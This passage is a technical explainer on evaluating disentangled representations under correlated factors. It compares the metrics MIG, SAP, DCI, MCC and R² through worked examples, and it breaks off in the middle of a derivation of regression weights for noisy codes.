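# Evaluating disentangled representations when the underlying factors are correlated

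## What are disentangled representations and correlated factors?

A disentangled representation encodes each underlying property of the data in a separate part of the representation. The idea comes from machine learning, where a model usually first turns an image or text into a vector of numbers. In most of these vectors, each number depends on many properties at once, which makes the vectors hard to interpret and adjust.

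Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, use pictures of a single object whose size, shape and colour vary. No single pixel records the size. Enlarging the object changes a large patch of pixels, and recolouring it changes many of the same ones. A disentangled representation would replace the pixels with a short list of numbers, in which one number changes only with size, another only with shape and another only with colour.

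The factors here are size, shape and colour. In the usual formal setup, a process g, unknown to the learner, turns a vector of factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) into an observation x = g(z). An encoder f, normally a neural network, maps the observation to a vector ẑ = f(x) with m coordinates. This vector is the representation, and each coordinate is a code. The term "code" is not used consistently. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call the whole vector a code, while Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, call each coordinate a code.

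### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Disentanglement has no agreed definition, but in 2018 two groups independently proposed nearly the same three criteria. Ridgeway and Mozer called them modularity, compactness and explicitness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Their use of "disentanglement" for one criterion is a little confusing because the word also refers to the overall goal.

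A representation is modular if each code captures at most one factor. It is compact if each factor sits in a single code (Ridgeway and Mozer allow "one or a few"). It is explicit if a predictor can recover the factors from the representation. The two groups define explicitness slightly differently. Ridgeway and Mozer want the mapping from codes to factor values to be simple, for example linear, whereas Eastwood and Williams measure the error of the chosen predictor, so their score depends on how powerful that predictor is. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, later split this criterion into how much information about a factor the representation holds and how much predictor capacity is needed to extract it.

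Compactness is the least widely accepted criterion. Ridgeway and Mozer would drop it from the definition, and they give the example of an object's orientation. If orientation is stored as one number from 0° to 360°, 359° lies far from 1°, though the two objects look almost identical. Storing the sine and cosine removes the jump but takes two codes. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) add that a factor such as facial expression probably does not fit on one axis. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), which defines disentanglement through the symmetries of the data, also lets a factor occupy several dimensions and does not require linearity. Nearly everyone keeps modularity in the definition. *Measuring Disentanglement* points out that modularity implies compactness when there are exactly as many codes as factors and the representation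 covers every factor, because d factors must fit into d codes without sharing, so each gets one. Compactness does not imply modularity even then, because two factors could share one code and leave another empty.

### Measuring dependence

Two factors A and B are independent if knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, that is, if p(a, b) = p(a) p(b) for all values. Suppose half the objects in a collection of pictures are small and half are large, and half are red and half are blue. If size and color are independent, each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the objects. If instead 40% are small and red, 40% are large and blue, and 10% fall into each of the other two combinations, size and color are correlated.

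Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

ρ(A, B) = E[(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B)] / (σ_A σ_B)

Here E is the average, μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 0.6 for the skewed collection when sizes and colours are written as 0 and 1. It measures only linear relationships. For example, if A is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and B = A², the correlation is zero even though A completely determines B.

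Information theory does not have that blind spot. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(B) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

Colour in the example has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears, on average, once one learns the other variable:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

If an object is small, it has an 80% chance of being red, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its colour. By symmetry, the same uncertainty remains if the object is large. The mutual information between size and colour is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

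Conditional independence means that A and B carry no information about each other once a third variable C is known:

p(a, b | c) = p(a | c) p(b | c), or equivalently I(A; B | C) = 0

The literature on disentanglement mostly says "correlated" for any kind of dependence, whether or not ρ would pick it up.

### Where dependence comes from

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of photographs of people, with foot length and body height as two of the factors. The field's idealised datasets would contain as many short people with long feet as short people with short feet, but no realistic collection does. A model trained only on a realistic collection may well learn a single "size" variable instead of representing foot length and height separately.

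Träuble and colleagues argue that a model should represent two factors separately even if they really are correlated. Such a model should perform better when the population changes, and should be able to represent a longer foot on the same body. They also raise a concern about fairness: if one of the factors is a protected attribute such as sex, it may indirectly influence a decision that uses the other.

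Dependence can arise because one factor causes another, as when a wire's temperature changes its resistance. It can also arise from a common cause, called a confounder. Age and sex, for example, affect both foot length and height. In *Stature estimation from footprint measurements in Bangladeshi adults*, Asadujjaman, Rashid and colleagues (2020) report measurements for 115 men and 129 women, after removing outliers. The distance from heel to second toe in the right footprint correlated with height at 0.55 among the men and 0.51 among the women, but at 0.79 in the pooled sample. Pooling raised the correlation because the men were on average 13 cm taller and had longer footprints. The published means and standard deviations imply that the difference between the sexes accounts for about 73% of the pooled covariance. *Forensic stature estimation*, a systematic review of footprint studies, finds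 that pooling the sexes often gives a higher correlation in other populations too.

Sex explains only part of the correlation between foot length and height. If it were the only common cause, the two would be conditionally independent given sex, and the correlations within each sex would be near zero instead of near 0.5. Presumably other common causes, such as genes and nutrition, affect the whole body.

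The remaining source is selection, meaning who or what gets into the dataset. Selection can weaken a dependence (a dataset of only men would show 0.55 where a mixed one shows 0.79) or create one where none existed. Träuble and colleagues deliberately create one in Shapes3D, a set of computer-rendered scenes in which object size and viewing angle vary independently. They draw training images with probability proportional to exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²), where c₁ and c₂ are the two factors and α puts them on a common scale. The selected images cluster along a diagonal, more tightly when σ is smaller.

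They had to add the dependence artificially because the popular benchmarks contain none. That has changed slowly. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) still describes its main datasets as simple scenarios with independent factors, unlike real-world cases, and puts the correlated ones in an appendix.

### Unlikely combinations and impossible ones

Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible, and Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, build on that difference. The support of a distribution is the set of values with non-zero probability. Dependence is partial if the support still factorises, meaning that any value of one factor can occur with any value of the others:

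support(z₁, …, z_d) = support(z₁) × … × support(z_d)

Independent factors always satisfy this, but many dependent ones do too. Dependence is complete when some combinations never occur.

A correlation coefficient does not show whether some combinations of factor values are missing. Suppose that in a second collection of pictures, 50% of objects are small and red, 25% are large and red, 25% are large and blue, and none are small and blue. The correlation is 0.58, slightly lower than the 0.6 of the first collection, which contained every combination. But only the first collection has small blue objects on which to test an encoder.

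In the extreme case, one factor is a function of others. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable factors: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Temperature fixes resistance, and V = IR by Ohm's law, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that keeps only T and I loses no information, but one that tracks all four is also acceptable. The right description depends on its use and can't be determined from the data. A thermostat that ties current loosely to temperature creates a much weaker dependence, since both remain free to vary.

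The line between partial and complete correlation is blurry in practice. Träuble and colleagues use σ = 0.2 as the strongest setting in many of their experiments, with each factor scaled from 0 to 1. At that setting, their sampling formula gives the corner farthest from the diagonal about four millionths of the weight of a point on it. Although the correlation is formally partial, it is effectively complete in any training set of ordinary size, and they treat such combinations as having zero probability.

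### Dependent factors, dependent codes and mixed codes

Dependence among the true factors is a property of the data, and dependence among the codes is a property of the encoder's output on those data. Entanglement, or mixing, is a property of the encoder as a function. A code is entangled if it responds to more than one factor. People often conflate these three properties, which causes much of the confusion about evaluation.

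We can rescale height and foot length to mean 0 and variance 1 and call them z₁ and z₂. A perfect encoder outputs ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₂, so its codes have the same correlation as the factors, which is 0.79 in the pooled footprint data. Another encoder might output the sum z₁ + z₂ (roughly, overall size) and the difference z₁ − z₂ (how short the feet are for the body). Each of these codes mixes both factors equally, but the covariance between the codes is Var(z₁) − Var(z₂) = 0, whatever the correlation between the factors.

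| Correlation of the factors | Codes | Mixed? | Correlation of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | z₁ and z₂ | no | 0 |
| 0 | z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ | yes | 0 |
| 0 | z₁ and z₁ + z₂ | yes | 0.71 |
| 0.79 | z₁ and z₂ | no | 0.79 |
| 0.79 | z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ | yes | 0 |

So whether the codes are correlated is not evidence of whether the encoder is disentangled. Roth and colleagues criticize the standard unsupervised approach of training for statistically independent codes and treating the result as disentangled.

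The definition of modularity has the same problem. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, illustrate it with fruit. If a code records the shape of a banana, the colour is most likely yellow, perhaps green, rarely red, so even a perfect shape code carries information about colour. A code that fully captures one factor therefore cannot literally contain "information about at most one factor", which is one reason the metrics fail under correlation. Almudévar and Ortega instead require that the shape code carry no further information about colour once the true shape is known. In the footprint example, the code z₁ passes because someone who already knows a person's height learns nothing more from it. The code z₁ + z₂ fails badly because subtracting the known height reveals the foot size.

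Shu and colleagues test whether a representation mixes factors by varying some factors while holding others fixed. The first check fixes an object's size and resamples its other factors as they occur at that size; the size code should not change. The second fixes the other factors and resamples the size; no other code should change. Neither check requires independent factors, but both require that the resampled factors can still vary once the others are fixed. If size completely determined colour, fixing the size would also fix the colour, and a code that mixed the two would pass.

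### Three grades of recovery

Even a perfect encoder cannot be expected to return height first and in centimetres, because nothing in the pictures fixes the order or the units. Theorists therefore say that an encoder recovers the factors "up to" a class of harmless changes. Feeding factors through the generating process and then the encoder gives a combined function h, with ẑ = h(z), and the grade depends on what h may do. Joshi and colleagues list the usual three, here for as many codes as factors:

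- Up to reordering and rescaling: h(z) = PDz, where D multiplies each factor by a non-zero constant and P shuffles the order. Foot length in inches followed by height in metres would qualify, and so would either with its sign flipped.
- Up to an invertible function of each factor: each code is h_j(z_π(j)), where π is a reordering and every h_j is smooth and can be undone. The logarithm of height and the cube of foot length would qualify.
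- Up to an invertible linear mixture: h(z) = Az + b, where A is any invertible matrix. The sum and the difference of height and foot length qualify here and under neither of the other two.

The strictest grade allows only reordering and rescaling, and it is a special case of each of the other two. Neither of those is a special case of the other, because the logarithm of height is a function of one factor but not a linear mixture, and a sum of two factors is a linear mixture but not a function of one factor.

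The three definitions constrain the function h but not the probability distribution of the factors, so the factors can be dependent to any degree. Whether a learner can reach a given grade from dependent data is a separate question that depends on further assumptions. Under the first two grades, the codes are exactly as dependent as the factors, because applying an invertible function to each variable leaves mutual information unchanged. For example, the logarithm of height and the cube of foot length have the same mutual information as height and foot length, even if the correlation coefficient changes.

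How useful a linear predictor's score is depends on what the representation is for. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe a mixture in which every code holds equal information about every factor. A linear predictor recovers all the factors perfectly, yet the representation gets a disentanglement score of zero, the worst possible. It works as well as any other for reading off a person's height. But changing a single code can't lengthen the foot while leaving height fixed, so anyone who wants to do that must first find the unmixing matrix.

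## How do the standard metrics compute a score?

Most standard metrics compute a score in two steps. They first fill a table with numbers that measure how strongly each code is related to each factor, one number per pair. They then condense the table into a single score, usually between 0 and 1. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a large comparison of training methods and metrics, treats the two steps as separate choices. Filling the table requires the true factor values, so researchers mostly use datasets they generated themselves.

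A small example shows how the metrics differ. Two factors, z₁ and z₂, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are independent. (Correlated factors would change most of the scores below even if the encoder stayed the same.) Three encoders turn them into two codes:

- The clean encoder outputs z₁ and z₂.
- The half-mixed encoder outputs z₁ and z₁ + z₂.
- The fully mixed encoder outputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂.

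None of them loses information, because adding or subtracting the codes always gives back both factors.

### MIG and SAP: the gap between the best two codes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG. It measures how much more the best code tells about a factor than the second-best code does:

MIG = (1/d) Σₖ [I(ẑ_a; zₖ) − I(ẑ_b; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

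For each factor zₖ, ẑ_a is the code with the most information about it and ẑ_b is the code with the second most. Dividing the gap between these two amounts by the factor's entropy keeps the result between 0 and 1.

In the clean encoder, ẑ₁ holds 1 bit about z₁ and ẑ₂ holds none. The gap is 1 for both factors, so MIG is 1. In the fully mixed encoder, the sum z₁ + z₂ determines z₁ when it equals 0 or 2, which happens half the time, and otherwise gives no information about z₁, so it holds 0.5 bits on average. The difference z₁ − z₂ also holds 0.5 bits, so the gap and MIG are both 0. The half-mixed encoder has gaps of 1 − 0.5 for z₁ and 0.5 − 0 for z₂, so its MIG is 0.5.

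Chen and colleagues chose a gap rather than the best code's information alone because they wanted to penalise both rotated codes and duplicated ones. MIG therefore tests compactness, and it can miss a failure of modularity completely. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are binary and an encoder outputs 2z₁ + z₂ and a constant. The first code takes the values 0 to 3 and determines both factors, the constant carries no information, and MIG is 1. *FAVAE* (2019), a paper on disentangling sequences, reports that strong regularisation gathered all the factors in one code and MIG became large. The paper leaves such cases out of its experiments.

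Separated attribute predictability, or SAP, comes from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017). It uses the same gap but measures prediction quality:

SAP = (1/d) Σₖ (S_ak − S_bk)

Here S_jk measures how well code j alone predicts factor k, and a and b are again the best code and the runner-up. For continuous factors, S is normally the R² of a linear regression, which equals the squared correlation when there is one predictor. For categorical factors, it is the accuracy of a simple classifier.

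With R², the clean encoder gets a SAP of 1 − 0 = 1. With accuracy it gets only 0.5, because a useless code still predicts a balanced binary factor correctly half the time. No encoder can score higher than that with accuracy on such factors, so a SAP of 0.5 may be mediocre or perfect. The fully mixed encoder gets 0 under both versions because its two codes predict each factor equally well.

A low SAP score does not rule out good disentanglement, according to the paper that introduced the metric, because two codes may follow the same factor and no other. A score can also be low because the codes have lost information. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows, for a linear model with normally distributed variables, that SAP and MIG both fall towards zero as the codes stop carrying information.

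### DCI: what a predictor uses

Eastwood and Williams gave each of their three criteria its own score, together called DCI. The method trains a probe (a simple predictor) for each factor, using all the codes at once, then measures each code's importance. With lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, the importance is the absolute weight. With decision trees, it is how much the splits on that code improve the prediction. The results form a matrix R, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of code i for factor j.

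The disentanglement score, DCI-D, works along the rows. It turns each code's importances into proportions and computes their entropy:

pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d

DCI-D = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ, where wᵢ is code i's share of the total importance

DCI-D tests modularity. A code that helps predict only one factor has zero entropy and gets Dᵢ = 1, while a code equally important for all factors gets 0. The weights keep unused codes from affecting the result.

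Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, with log m in place of log d. It is highest when one code holds all the importance for a factor, so it measures compactness. Informativeness is the quality of the probe's predictions, and it measures explicitness.

For the clean encoder, R has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all three scores are 1. For the fully mixed encoder, a linear probe recovers z₁ as half the sum of the codes and z₂ as half their difference. All four importances are equal, so disentanglement and completeness are 0 while informativeness stays at 1.

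For the half-mixed encoder, DCI-D scores the pure code ẑ₁ lower than the mixed code ẑ₂. A linear probe needs only ẑ₁ to predict z₁, but it needs ẑ₂ − ẑ₁ to predict z₂. The code ẑ₁ therefore matters for both factors and gets Dᵢ = 0, whereas ẑ₂ matters only for z₂ and gets Dᵢ = 1. The overall DCI-D, which is 0.41 if the codes are first scaled to equal variance, is fair for the encoder as a whole. The individual scores are misleading because importance measures which factors a code helps predict alongside the other codes, and these can differ from the factors the code responds to.

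### MCC and R²: matching and regression

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs every factor with a different code and averages the absolute correlations:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σₖ |Corr(zₖ, ẑ_π(k))|

The maximum runs over all possible pairings π. The clean encoder gets 1. In the fully mixed encoder, every code has a correlation of 0.71 with every factor (up to sign), so MCC is 0.71, a fairly high score for an encoder that separates nothing. No rotation of two independent factors with equal variance can get a lower MCC.

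With the usual Pearson correlation, MCC is 1 only if each code is a linear function of its own factor. This is the strictest grade of recovery, in which the codes match the factors except for order and scale. Some researchers instead use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. MCC is then also 1 if each code is any continuous, invertible function of its factor, such as a logarithm or a cube.

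R² is the share of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the codes explains, averaged over the factors:

R² = (1/d) Σₖ [1 − E(zₖ − z̃ₖ)² / Var(zₖ)]

where z̃ₖ is the regression's prediction. All three encoders get 1. As Joshi and colleagues point out, R² tests recovery up to an invertible linear mixture and cannot tell a mixture from a clean encoder. That is fine for checking a theorem that promises nothing more than a linear mixture.

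### Holding one factor fixed

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are named after the training methods they were introduced with. They fix one factor, vary the others at random, and test whether a classifier can identify the fixed factor from the codes. Both are meant to measure modularity.

The BetaVAE score uses pairs of images that share the value of one factor, called the fixed factor. It averages the absolute differences between their codes over a batch, then trains a linear classifier to predict the fixed factor from these averages. The classifier's accuracy is the score. If the encoder represents each factor in its own dimension, one average is zero, which identifies the fixed factor. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found that the score can reach 100% even if the encoder doesn't represent one of the factors, because the classifier can learn to predict the missing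 factor whenever all the averages are above zero. One of their trained models didn't encode the orientation of shapes and still got a perfect score.

The FactorVAE score was proposed to replace the BetaVAE score. It takes a batch of samples that share the value of one factor and divides each code's variance within the batch by its variance in the whole dataset. It keeps only the index of the code with the lowest ratio, and a majority vote links each index to a factor.

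Both metrics give the half-mixed encoder a perfect score. When z₁ is fixed, the code ẑ₁ is constant. When z₂ is fixed, ẑ₁ keeps its usual variance, while the variance of z₁ + z₂ falls by half. The code with the lowest ratio therefore always identifies the fixed factor, even though one of the codes mixes both factors. The fully mixed encoder scores 0.5, the accuracy of guessing between two factors. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement does not allow for correlated factors. A test that varies the other factors freely also needs every combination of factor values to be available.

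The table lists the scores. "Tolerates" refers to changes to a clean encoder that leave its score the same when the factors are independent and data is unlimited.

| Score | Mainly tests | Tolerates | Clean | Half-mixed | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | compactness | any invertible function of each factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAP (accuracy) | compactness | depends on the classifier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
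| SAP (R²) | compactness | rescaling | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DCI-D (linear probe) | modularity | any smooth invertible function of each factor | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| MCC (Pearson) | one code for each factor | rescaling | 1 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| R² | explicitness | any invertible linear mixture | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE | modularity | any invertible function of each factor | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Reordering the latent dimensions does not change the score under any of the standard metrics. A perfect score does not always imply the corresponding grade of recovery. For example, MIG gives a score of 1 to the code 2z₁ + z₂, which packs two factors into one dimension.

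### Choices that move a score

Computing MIG requires the mutual information, which is hard to estimate for continuous codes. The usual solution is to sort the values into bins and count how many fall in each. *A Sober Look* uses 20 bins and 10,000 images. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 20 bins on one dataset and 50 on another.

Bins of equal width can lower MIG when a code is a curved function of its factor. Suppose a factor is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and its code is the factor cubed. The code keeps all the information about the factor, and with exact mutual information MIG would be 1. But cubing moves values towards zero, so 46% of the codes land in the middle two of 20 bins. If the factor also has 20 bins, MIG drops to about 0.68. Bins with equal numbers of samples would bring it back to 1.

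Binning also inflates estimates of mutual information when there are few samples. With 20 bins for each variable and 1,000 samples, a code that is independent of a factor will appear to share roughly a quarter of a bit with it. This probably contributes to the MIG of only about 0.8 that Joshi and colleagues found for a perfect encoder of independent factors, using 1,000 samples.

The formula for the gap varies between papers. Chen and colleagues divide each gap by the factor's entropy, while *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) divides it by the total information that all the codes hold about the factor. This would raise the half-mixed encoder's score from 0.5 to 0.67. A larger problem with the 2021 formula is that a factor can get a perfect score if one code holds a trace of information about it and the other codes hold none.

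DCI depends on the probe and on the definition of importance. For the half-mixed encoder, a linear probe gives a DCI-D of 0.41 with codes scaled to equal variance and 0.33 with unscaled codes. A single decision tree gives 0.31 or 0.65, depending on how it breaks a tie between two equally good splits. Forests average over these tie-breaks, but two papers that both report "DCI-D" may still have measured different quantities.

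Lasso also handles duplicate codes poorly. *Measuring Disentanglement* scored encoders that stored each factor in two or four identical codes. Lasso uses only one of the copies, so it gave a perfect completeness score of 1.0 both times. A random forest gave 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four. MIG and SAP gave 0 in both cases because they measure the gap between the top two codes, which is zero whether there are two copies or four.

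Sample size matters most for scores that search over many codes. A random representation should get a score near 0, but with few samples some code will match each factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues show that for m random codes and n samples, MCC grows roughly as

√(2 ln m / n)

and they recommend reporting a null baseline, the score of a random representation of the same size. In one of their tests with half as many codes as samples, pure noise received an MCC of 0.83. They conclude that MCC is unreliable once m/n exceeds about 0.1.

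That rule looks too simple, because the baseline from their formula depends on more than the ratio of codes to samples. The baseline is 0.48 for 10 codes and 20 samples, but 0.05 for 4,096 codes and 8,192 samples, which have the same ratio. For 4,096 codes and only 400 samples, it is 0.20. Computing the baseline for each case is safer than relying on a threshold.

In the same tests, R² stayed near zero for random codes because it was computed on held-out data. DCI-D needed at least 500 samples to stabilize, whereas MCC had mostly stabilized by 100.

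### What the comparisons found

In 2019, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, in *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, asked two things of five metrics. A metric should give a high score to every representation with the property that it is meant to test, and a low score to every representation without it. They built counterexamples for four of the five:

- BetaVAE gave 0.997 to an encoder in which each of three codes copied one of two factors at random.
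- FactorVAE gave 1 to three codes that were all weighted sums of the same three factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6.
- DCI-D gave only 0.6 to 11 codes that each devoted 80% of their importance to one factor and spread the rest evenly over the other ten. Entropy punishes many small leaks heavily.
- SAP gave 0.32 to an encoder whose codes were the 15th powers of the factors, because a straight line fits such a curve badly.

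SAP can also be too high. If the factors are spread evenly around zero, adding the code z₁² + z₂² to a clean encoder leaves SAP, computed with R², at 1, because the new code has no linear correlation with either factor. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give a similar example with higher powers.

Only MIG passed. This result is weaker than it sounds because MIG was tested for compactness, which a single code holding several factors can satisfy. The proof also assumes that mutual information is known exactly, with no binning or sampling error.

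*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) made a different recommendation. It tested the metrics on encoders built with known defects of varying severity. In one test, eight codes each blended two neighbouring factors, arranged in a ring. BetaVAE gave a perfect score even when the blend was half and half, because each factor still affected a distinctive pair of codes. (The fully mixed encoder above avoids a perfect score only because it has just one pair of codes.) DCI could distinguish a code that mixes two factors from one that mixes all eight, but some of the other metrics could not because they fell to 0.

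The metrics ranked differently under noise. Scores from MIG and related metrics fell quickly as noise was added to a perfect encoder, because noise pushes codes into neighbouring bins. DCI was robust to noise, but its lasso version also gave pure noise a score above 0.3. The random forest version did not, and the paper called it the best all-round metric, although it was the slowest to compute and its scores still varied by about 0.03 with 10,000 samples.

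When an encoder stored an angle as a sine and a cosine, the scores were particularly confusing. MIG was 0 and SAP was 0.6. The forest version of DCI described the encoder correctly, with 1.0 for modularity and 0.7 for compactness. SAP was 0.6 only because the sine has a fairly strong linear correlation with an angle between 0 and 2π, while the cosine has none.

These disagreements also occur with trained models. *A Sober Look* shows two models that separate the factors of Shapes3D about equally well when judged by eye. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI-D of 0.77, and the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI-D of 0.94, so the two metrics rank the models in opposite order. The metrics tend to agree across thousands of models, but that overall trend is little help in choosing between two particular models.

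Later work confirmed some of these findings and weakened the case for a single best metric. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) used the same metrics to score an entangled encoder. BetaVAE gave it 0.89 and FactorVAE 0.83, while MIG gave it 0.18 and DCI-D 0.28. For a perfectly modular nonlinear encoder, MIG gave 0.88 and DCI-D gave 1.

Joshi and colleagues then found failures, even with independent factors, that the early comparisons had mostly missed. When they increased the number of codes per factor from 1.5 to 10, DCI-D for a linear mixture rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, though the mixture was no less entangled. Presumably some of the many random mixtures happen to lie close to a single factor, and the probe relies on those. MCC was instead too low when each factor was spread over several codes, falling from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to 0.65 with ten, although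 the codes together still determined every factor.

Some metrics can also fail to penalize missing factors. When an encoder kept only one factor out of ten, MCC stayed at 1 because the implementation averaged only over the factors it had matched. Dividing by all ten would have given 0.1, and R² was correctly about 0.1. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI-D approaches 1 with unlimited data, since a factor that no code predicts receives no importance and drops out of the average, but DCI-D declined steadily in one of their experiments. The difference may arise because many tree-based implementations scale the importances for each factor to add up to one, in which case a missing factor would still count.

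### Which metrics papers use

Joshi and colleagues also counted how many of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 used each metric. MCC appeared in 25, R² in 9, DCI in 2 and MIG in none. The papers came from major machine-learning venues and covered two fields, nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning. Researchers in the first field try to recover hidden sources from mixed signals, while those in the second look for factors that also have causal relationships. MCC appeared in 61% of the papers on nonlinear independent component analysis and 29% of those on causal representation learning.

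The search did not target the literature on variational autoencoders, where MIG, SAP and DCI originated, so the count is weak evidence of how common they are there. In the two fields the search covered, theorems often allow dependent factors, and MCC, the most popular metric, is least reliable when factors are dependent.

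## What does correlation do to the scores?

Correlation between factors can lower the score of a perfect encoder and raise the score of one that mixes factors, even though neither encoder changes. Every metric compares codes with factors on a particular dataset, and the dataset determines how well one factor predicts another.

The two binary factors from the previous section are still 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they now agree 90% of the time. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 45% of the data, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5%. For balanced binary factors, the correlation is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

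### Shared information lowers MIG and SAP

The clean encoder still outputs z₁ and z₂. Its first code holds the full 1 bit of information about z₁. Its second code used to hold none, but now it matches z₁ nine times out of ten. Someone who knows ẑ₂ is left with this much uncertainty about z₁:

H(z₁ | ẑ₂) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The second code therefore holds 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about z₁, and the gap between the two codes is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. By symmetry, the gap for z₂ is the same. Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit, so dividing by it leaves the gaps unchanged, and MIG falls from 1 to 0.47.

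SAP falls for the same reason. When SAP is computed from accuracy, ẑ₁ predicts z₁ correctly every time and ẑ₂ does so 90% of the time, so SAP drops from 0.5 to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. When it is computed from R², ẑ₁ scores 1 and ẑ₂ scores the squared correlation, 0.8² = 0.64, so SAP drops from 1 to 0.36.

Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021) worked out the general case for MIG in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*. If each code is an invertible function of its own factor, the gap for factor zᵢ is H(zᵢ | zⱼ), where zⱼ is the factor encoded by the code with the second-highest mutual information with zᵢ. The more information the two factors share, the smaller the gap.

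In their practical example, they trained a variational autoencoder on recordings of single musical notes, training one code to follow a note's brightness and another to follow its depth. Both properties depend heavily on the sound's frequency spectrum, so they are strongly correlated. Rank correlations between the codes and the properties indicated that the training had worked, yet MIG stayed around 0.01.

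The formula is better evidence than the experiment, where MIG may have been low partly because the codes really were mixed. A code that blended brightness with depth would also have had a high rank correlation with both, so only an encoder with a known formula can rule out mixing.

Very strong correlation also undermines the scores that hold one factor fixed. The FactorVAE score depends on finding the code that varies least within a batch of samples that share one factor's value. If the two binary factors agreed 99% of the time and the unfixed one varied as it does in the data, they would agree on every sample in more than half of all batches of 64, and both codes would be constant in those batches.

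### A mixed encoder can overtake the clean one

The fully mixed encoder outputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and its MIG was 0 when the factors were independent. With correlated factors, the sum is 0 or 2 in 90% of cases, and either value determines both factors, so the sum holds 0.9 bits about each. The difference determines the factors only when they disagree, so it holds 0.1 bits about each. The gap is the same for both factors and gives a MIG of 0.8, compared with 0.47 for the clean encoder.

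The same thing happens to SAP. The table lists every score before and after the correlation changes. The scores again assume exact information and no noise, and DCI-D again uses a linear probe on codes of equal variance.

| Score | Clean, ρ = 0 → 0.8 | Half-mixed, ρ = 0 → 0.8 | Fully mixed, ρ = 0 → 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 → 0.47 | 0.5 → 0.23 | 0 → 0.80 |
| SAP (accuracy) | 0.5 → 0.10 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0 → 0.40 |
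| SAP (R²) | 1 → 0.36 | 0.5 → 0.18 | 0 → 0.80 |
| DCI-D | 1 → 1 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0 → 0 |
| MCC | 1 → 1 | 0.85 → 0.97 | 0.71 → 0.63 |
| R² | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

When two factors are nearly the same, their sum almost determines both, while their difference carries little information about either. The sum then becomes the best code for both factors, which clearly violates modularity, but MIG and SAP measure only the gap between the best and second-best code for each factor. In this example, the fully mixed encoder starts to score higher than the clean one at a correlation of 0.5 under SAP with accuracy, 0.62 under SAP with R² and 0.66 under MIG.

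Training that favours uncorrelated codes pushes an encoder towards the sum and difference of the factors, which stay uncorrelated even when the factors are correlated. Someone choosing the model with the highest MIG would then choose one that mixes the factors over one that separates them. So H(zᵢ | zⱼ) is the gap of a perfect encoder but not the largest possible gap, although Watcharasupat and Lerch describe it as a bound.

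### Noise makes DCI-D fall too

DCI-D stays at 1 for the clean encoder because the probe takes both codes as input together. To predict z₁, a regression gives ẑ₁ a weight of 1 and ẑ₂ a weight of 0, because ẑ₂ is informative about z₁ but adds no information once ẑ₁ is known.

This changes as soon as the codes are slightly inaccurate. Let the factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let each code be its own factor plus independent noise with variance s. The codes then have variance 1 + s and covariance ρ, and z₁ has covariance 1 with ẑ₁ and ρ with ẑ₂. Solving the regression for z₁ gives these weights:

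weight on its own code = (1 + s − ρ²) / ((1 + s)² − ρ²)

weight on the other code = sρ / ((1 + s)² − ρ²)

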